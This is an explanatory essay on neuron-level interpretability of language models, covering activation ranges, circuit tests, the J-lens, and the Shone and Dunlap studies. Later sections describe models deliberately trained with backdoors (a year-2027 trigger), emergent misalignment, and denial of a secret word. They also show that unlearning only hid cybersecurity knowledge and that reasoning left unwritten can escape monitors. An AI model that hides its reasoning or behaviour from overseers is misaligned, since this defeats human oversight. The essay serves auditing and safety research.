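If weak and strong activations of the same neuron mean different things, researchers could describe each range separately instead of ignoring the weaker one. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) studied several language models and found that even the neurons most important to one concept consistently responded to others. But a neuron's activations for each concept tended to form a cluster, often close to a bell curve, that overlapped little with the others. Their method, NeuronLens, therefore assigns a concept to a range of a neuron's activation.

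Suppose a neuron's activations average 2 on texts about sport and 4 on texts about law, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. A dividing line at 3 would misclassify fewer than one text in 2,000 from either group. A researcher could then suppress sport by setting the activation to zero only when it is below 3, leaving the response to law alone. Haider and colleagues report that interventions of this kind manipulated the intended concept effectively and did substantially less damage to other concepts, and to the model in general, than switching off the whole neuron.

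We should expect some reduction in damage because the intervention leaves the neuron alone much of the time. Suppressing an equal number of randomly chosen firings would show how much of the benefit comes from picking the right range. Concepts are also easier to separate in a small labelled set than in open text, where many topics could fall in the same range.

These results are a reason to be cautious about descriptions based only on strong activations. In the example, such a description would call the neuron a law neuron and miss sport entirely. Cammarata says that weaker activations mostly occur for related things, which would make the omission less serious. Tigges and colleagues find that weaker activations have little influence on the output. The neuron in the example also adds the same vector for sport as for law, at half the size, so later layers would need other information or a threshold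 of their own to treat the two differently. A clear separation in the activations therefore doesn't by itself show that the network uses that separation.

### Readable neurons and understood networks

Cammarata's essay is 26,000 words long. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, but several prominent researchers were much less impressed.

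Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. For language models, "hunch" was a fair description in October, when the only public evidence was preliminary audits with a movable cut-off. It has fit less well since November, because the companion study includes tests that the descriptions could have failed.

Potts's other point is harder to answer with better measurements of neurons. In the earlier essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defended interpretability against several common objections but agreed that it had not yet come close to making AI safer. The example was GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without using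 any circuit or neuron. By that standard, a large share of readable neurons becomes important once someone uses them to detect or correct a problem that other methods miss.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. His team had already moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that they now work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure their progress by experiment. Someone with those priorities could accept the 90% figure and still see little reason to change what they work on.

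Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Both his figure and the 90% figure could be right, because they measure different things. Researchers could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them, along with the attention heads, combine to produce an answer. There was a similar gap on a small scale in GPT-2 Small, where the account of each head that picks out names held up better than the account of the whole circuit.

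Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far. He said that the news had limits and wasn't a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. If Qwen's neurons often represent things jointly, as InceptionV1's curve detectors represent the angle of a curve, even a complete and accurate list of their main jobs would leave out much of what the model represents.

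## Neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, judged by what they add to the output

Most neuron labels describe the text that activates a neuron, not the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. This is true of the labels that Choi and colleagues produced for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Two 2026 studies of the same model focused more on what its neurons add to the output.

### How many neurons a circuit needs

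Arora and colleagues used subject-verb agreement to test whether neurons make worse building blocks for circuits than the features of sparse autoencoders. After "The secretaries near the cars", Llama should prefer "have" to "has". Each prompt is paired with one whose subject differs in number ("The secretary near the cars"), and d is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect one. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

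They ranked the units by their estimated effect on d, kept the top ones and replaced all the others with their averages. If d₀ is the value of d when every unit is at its average, the circuit's faithfulness is

(d with only the circuit − d₀) ÷ (d in the full model − d₀)

They also removed the circuit, kept the rest of the model, and called the resulting fraction completeness. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Suppose d is 4 in the full model and d₀ is 1. If d is 3.7 with the circuit alone and 1.3 with only the rest of the model, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. This test is less strict than the search through subsets that exposed gaps in GPT-2's name-picking circuit, because it only removes the circuit as a whole.

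Neurons did badly in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had instead measured the coordinates of the vector that a whole MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Each coordinate mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer and, like BERT's neuron 221, is no more special than any other direction. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

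A better method of ranking the neurons, called RelP, closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. Integrated gradients, the usual method and the one behind knowledge neurons, is noisy in deep networks and needs several passes through the model, while RelP needs one. For each prompt, RelP freezes the attention weights, the normalisation's divisor and the switching part of Swish at their actual values, which makes most of the network linear. Where the network still multiplies two signals, RelP gives each half the credit. A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two paired prompts, multiplied by the slope of d. For example, a neuron that goes from 1 to 3 where the slope is 0.2 scores 0.4. The researchers used the frozen network only for ranking and tested the circuits on the original model.

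With this ranking, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's total, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits built from autoencoder features were no sparser, even though the rules slightly favoured them. Autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and a circuit could include the leftover error as a single unit, however much information it held. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

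A list of 200 neurons is only part of the explanation, because information about "secretaries" has to reach the position where the model predicts the verb, and only attention heads can move it there.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. This task has a hidden intermediate step, such as Texas when the model goes from Dallas to Austin. The researchers found small sets of neurons that encode such steps, including the one from city to state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer. This is causal evidence for a positive claim about what a group of neurons does on questions of this type, though the same neurons could have other roles elsewhere.

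### The J-lens

Researchers need a way to interpret a neuron's output vector w to determine what the neuron contributes. The logit lens multiplies w by the unembedding U. As *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains, this assumes that all layers share one coordinate system. The assumption works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, because the remaining layers still have to transform the vector into the form that U decodes.

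The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes these remaining layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it as a way to find concepts that a model is poised to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry shows how much one number in a later vector changes when one number in an earlier vector changes slightly. These slopes differ from text to text, so the researchers average them over a large number of token positions and get one matrix J for each layer. The two lenses then compute

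Logit lens: U · w

J-lens: U · J · w

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "John". A neuron in an early layer writes (1, 0), so the logit lens gives "Paris" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0. But the later layers, on average, turn (1, 0) into (0.1, 0.8). The J-lens therefore gives "Paris" 0.1 and "John" 0.8, which is closer to the neuron's effect on the output. The real J-lens also counts effects on later tokens.

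Because the J-lens averages slopes across contexts, opposite effects can cancel out. If a vector raised the logit of "John" in half of all contexts and lowered it equally in the other half, the J-lens would show nothing. The slopes also describe small changes, so they may be wrong for a neuron that fires strongly. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* relates the J-lens to the best possible linear reading and works out how such nonlinear effects make the two differ. Some token positions also contribute very noisy slopes. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic dealt with these in October 2026 by sorting each layer's activations into clusters, fitting a Jacobian to each cluster and learning how to weight them. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The improved version, the J++ lens, showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

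Even a perfect lens of this kind describes a neuron's effects only in terms of the words it makes more likely. An entropy neuron mainly changes how confident the model is, so its readout could look empty even though the neuron has a clear function.

### Three objections to neurons

Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellows programme, used the J-lens to re-examine three reasons for giving up on neurons. The reasons were that a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, that the representation of a concept seems to change between layers, and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

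They reply to the first objection that a neuron's triggers can be unrelated without its contributions being unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still add one concept in many situations that have little to do with each other, so this result doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a main function. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job measures something different, because a job in that sense includes the trigger.

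To test the second objection, the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers. Most of the moved outputs still promoted words for the original concept, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. A neuron's output therefore keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is compatible with the failures of the logit lens, which skips the last few layers. A vector inserted at layer 10 or 20 still passes through them, so it can have the same effect from either layer if they are what converts it into word predictions.

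The third objection was right about the numbers. 凤凰网 reports that for 15 of 18 facts, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the fact. The original study of knowledge neurons needed only a handful per fact, though it measured a drop in probability, not a lost answer. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that help recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. Borges is also a famous Latin American writer, so the answer fits the information that the intervention left intact. Shone and Dunlap suggest that some of the false statements language models make could arise in the same way, when a piece of knowledge is missing and the model gives an answer that fits the rest.

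A neuron that contributes "Latin American" would help with hundreds of facts, and the answer depends on many such contributions together, so the neuron's main function is probably not to store the fact. "Related to the fact" is also a loose standard. The evidence would be more convincing if someone could guess the answer from the neurons' readouts without seeing the question.

### The John neuron

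Shone and Dunlap's best example is neuron 2760 in layer 28. It adds "John" when the prompt is a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description from Choi and colleagues doesn't mention John.

The neuron does this with its negative pole, because its activation is always negative when its gate is open, so it adds a negative multiple of w. For example, if each unit of w lowers the logit of "John" by 0.5, an activation of −6 raises it by 3. Someone who read only the words that w promotes would miss this, because "John" is at the opposite end of the ranking.

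Someone who judged the neuron only by these two triggers would call it polysemantic, but its output has one obvious meaning, "John". Every neuron has only one output vector by design, and each pole always pushes the output in the same direction. If that were enough for a main function, every neuron would have one, and the claim would be uninformative. The claim that this neuron's main function is to add "John" therefore has to mean that its vector has one readable meaning and that the neuron adds it when it fits the context.

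That version makes predictions that someone could check with a few more prompts.

| The prompt asks for | If the neuron responds when the answer is "John" | If it responds to password tools and Gospel authors |
|---|---|---|
| The first name of Lennon of the Beatles | Fires | Silent |
| Hashcat, another password cracker | Silent | Fires |
| The author of the second Gospel, Mark | Silent | Fires |

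Results like those in the middle column would support the description "supplies 'John' when the answer is someone or something of that name". The neuron would have one function with many triggers, and other components would have to represent which John the text is about. Results like those in the right-hand column would suggest two separate triggers that happen to share a useful output. In either case, measuring how much of the neuron's total effect comes from such prompts would require a broad sample of text.

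The verdict could also depend on the method. Presumably some earlier neurons recognise password crackers and others recognise Gospels, so Tigges and colleagues might find two modes here where the J-lens shows one concept.

Both triggers matter to anyone who wants to edit the model. Switching the neuron off to remove information about a hacking tool could also lower the probability the model assigns to the Gospel's author.

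### Detecting and steering

In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap test whether descriptions of neurons are good enough to act on. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chooses neurons in open-weight models, using the texts that activate each neuron most, its automated description and its J-lens readout, so the method needs no training or labelled examples.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore most useful for new kinds of harm that nobody has collected examples of yet. The result also supports the neurons' descriptions, since a neuron with a badly wrong description would not help detect the text it was chosen for.

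For steering, the researchers add a neuron's output vector to the residual stream themselves. This changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did, which confirms what the vector does once it is in the stream. But successful steering can't show that the neuron produces this behaviour in ordinary use, because the researchers choose when to add the vector and how strongly, which the neuron's activation normally determines. For example, a neuron that almost never fires could still have an output vector that steers very well.

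### Finding hidden behaviour

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. They first applied this to models that researchers had deliberately trained to have flaws. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Still others showed subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output seems unrelated to the trait.

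凤凰网 describes a blind test with 68 adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. Some models had learned false facts, and some assumed the user's gender. Others hinted at a secret word but never said it, and denied correct guesses. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each model without knowing how it had been trained. It audited each of the 58 models with a hidden behaviour three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set.

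| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's output | 40% |
| Output, plus pushing the model along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readouts | 75% |

The fair baseline for the neurons is 61%, because an auditor without them could still use the changed weights. The neurons added 14 percentage points, or about 25 correct audits. They were especially helpful when the behaviour never appeared in the output. One model would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and none of the audit prompts mentioned that year. The auditor with neuron readouts identified the behaviour in all three attempts.

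This seems to work because finetuning largely reuses neurons that acquired their roles in the original training. If a finetuned model starts to use its existing food neurons or future-year neurons in unusual ways, a correct description of those neurons is a strong clue. The auditor doesn't need the descriptions to be complete. It can investigate a misleading clue and discard it, and it can miss one neuron if several others point to the same behaviour.

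The percentages cover only models with something to find. An auditor that suspects every model could score well on these, so its verdicts on clean models matter just as much in practice. The judge, also Claude Opus 5.5, marked the answers against a description of each model's training, but nobody has such an answer key for a newly trained model with unknown flaws.

### Forgotten or only hidden

Developers sometimes train a model to unlearn dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. They usually check the result with multiple-choice questions. Shone and Dunlap used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, to examine publicly available models that had been through this training.

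On questions answered with A, B, C or D, some models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. But a model can fail to pick the right letter and still retain the information needed to answer, so the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. According to 凤凰网, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before.

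Neurons helped to show how the training had hidden the answers. In models trained with the methods that looked most successful on the letter test, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's internal computation. In models trained with four other methods, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers and then disappears close to the output. Those methods made neurons that were active on all kinds of text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly, or hundreds of times as strongly for one method, TAR.

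In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning was enough to make some right answers rank first again. The restored neurons could have carried the answers with them, since activation patching can supply information as well as reveal it. Another experiment avoids this problem by using two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, that shift the model's activations in one direction whenever the input is a question about cybersecurity. With that direction removed, the right answer ranked first in 72–84% of cases, up from 32–47%. Removing the same direction for every question can't add information about which of the four answers is right, so the model must still have had the knowledge.

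That result also suggests that more than 14 of the models still have the knowledge. If both sets of percentages refer to the same questions, a model that ranked 32–47% of answers correctly would have counted among the other nine. An earlier study also suggests that unlearned models can keep knowledge. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other facts that the models couldn't have worked out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level.

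Hiding an answer still has some value, because it stops people who just ask for it. But a low score shows only that the model's usual way of reaching the knowledge is blocked. It doesn't establish that training has removed the knowledge, which would mean the model has no way left to reach it.

### Why a rare second function matters

A positive claim has the same limitation, because it doesn't rule out rare functions like the tornado mode of Qwen's Colorado neuron. Whether such a function matters depends on its consequences, which the definition of a main function doesn't consider. A function that accounts for 0.01% of a neuron's effect could be harmless, or could be the part of a backdoor that recognises the year 2027.

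Testing more text helps only slowly. Suppose researchers check a neuron on 10,000 randomly chosen passages and find that the description fits every time. A second trigger that occurs in 0.03% of passages would still have a 5% chance of escaping them, because

(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the model then processed a billion passages a day, it could encounter this trigger 300,000 times. This assumes that those passages would be similar to the text the researchers used, which testingthewaters gave reasons to doubt.

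An auditor looking for clues can tolerate this uncertainty. Safety assurance needs an exclusive claim of some sort, because it has to show that a model will not do something dangerous. It would be enough to show that nothing the neurons do, alone or together, leads to the dangerous behaviour on the inputs the model will receive. This doesn't require showing that each neuron has only one function, which may be impossible, but it is still much harder than labelling each neuron correctly.

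Descriptions of what a neuron writes have an advantage over descriptions of what activates it because they still apply to text that researchers have never tried. An unforeseen input can make the John neuron fire at the wrong time or with unusual strength, but the neuron can still only add or subtract the same vector. How useful this is depends on the later layers, which could use the vector differently in an unusual context. The J-lens would be a poor guide to such a case because it averages over ordinary contexts.

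It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to the most capable models. Shone and Dunlap worked with open-weight models. Goodfire uses similar techniques, and testingthewaters regrets that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether they work on models whose architecture is secret, though some of the work probably transfers.

### What two laboratories decided to work on

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to what it called pragmatic interpretability because progress on complete reverse engineering had been disappointing. The team now tries simple methods first. By that standard, Shone and Dunlap's comparison with keyword search and trained classifiers matters as much as their descriptions of the neurons.

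Anthropic's interpretability team set out similar priorities a year later. According to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team was prioritising research that could affect safety within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to monitor reasoning that models don't put into words and explain why models misbehave, while continuing basic research on how they think and generalise. 新浪网 adds that complete reverse engineering may not be possible in the short term, because many mechanisms can contribute to a single behaviour.

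The more immediate reason is that monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning may become less effective. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model can plan something without writing it out, a monitor has to look at the model's activations.

To explain misbehaviour, the team changes the context, samples new responses, and looks for the components that made the difference. AI agents have made some early progress in locating components connected with alignment problems. This work can use positive claims directly, since explaining one incident only requires identifying what the components did in it. Monitoring is more demanding, because a monitor that watches the right components for known kinds of deception could miss a new kind that uses other components. Sina reports that Anthropic doesn't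 yet consider its methods for reading activations reliable enough to be the main safeguard, but already uses them to catch problems that monitoring of outputs might miss.
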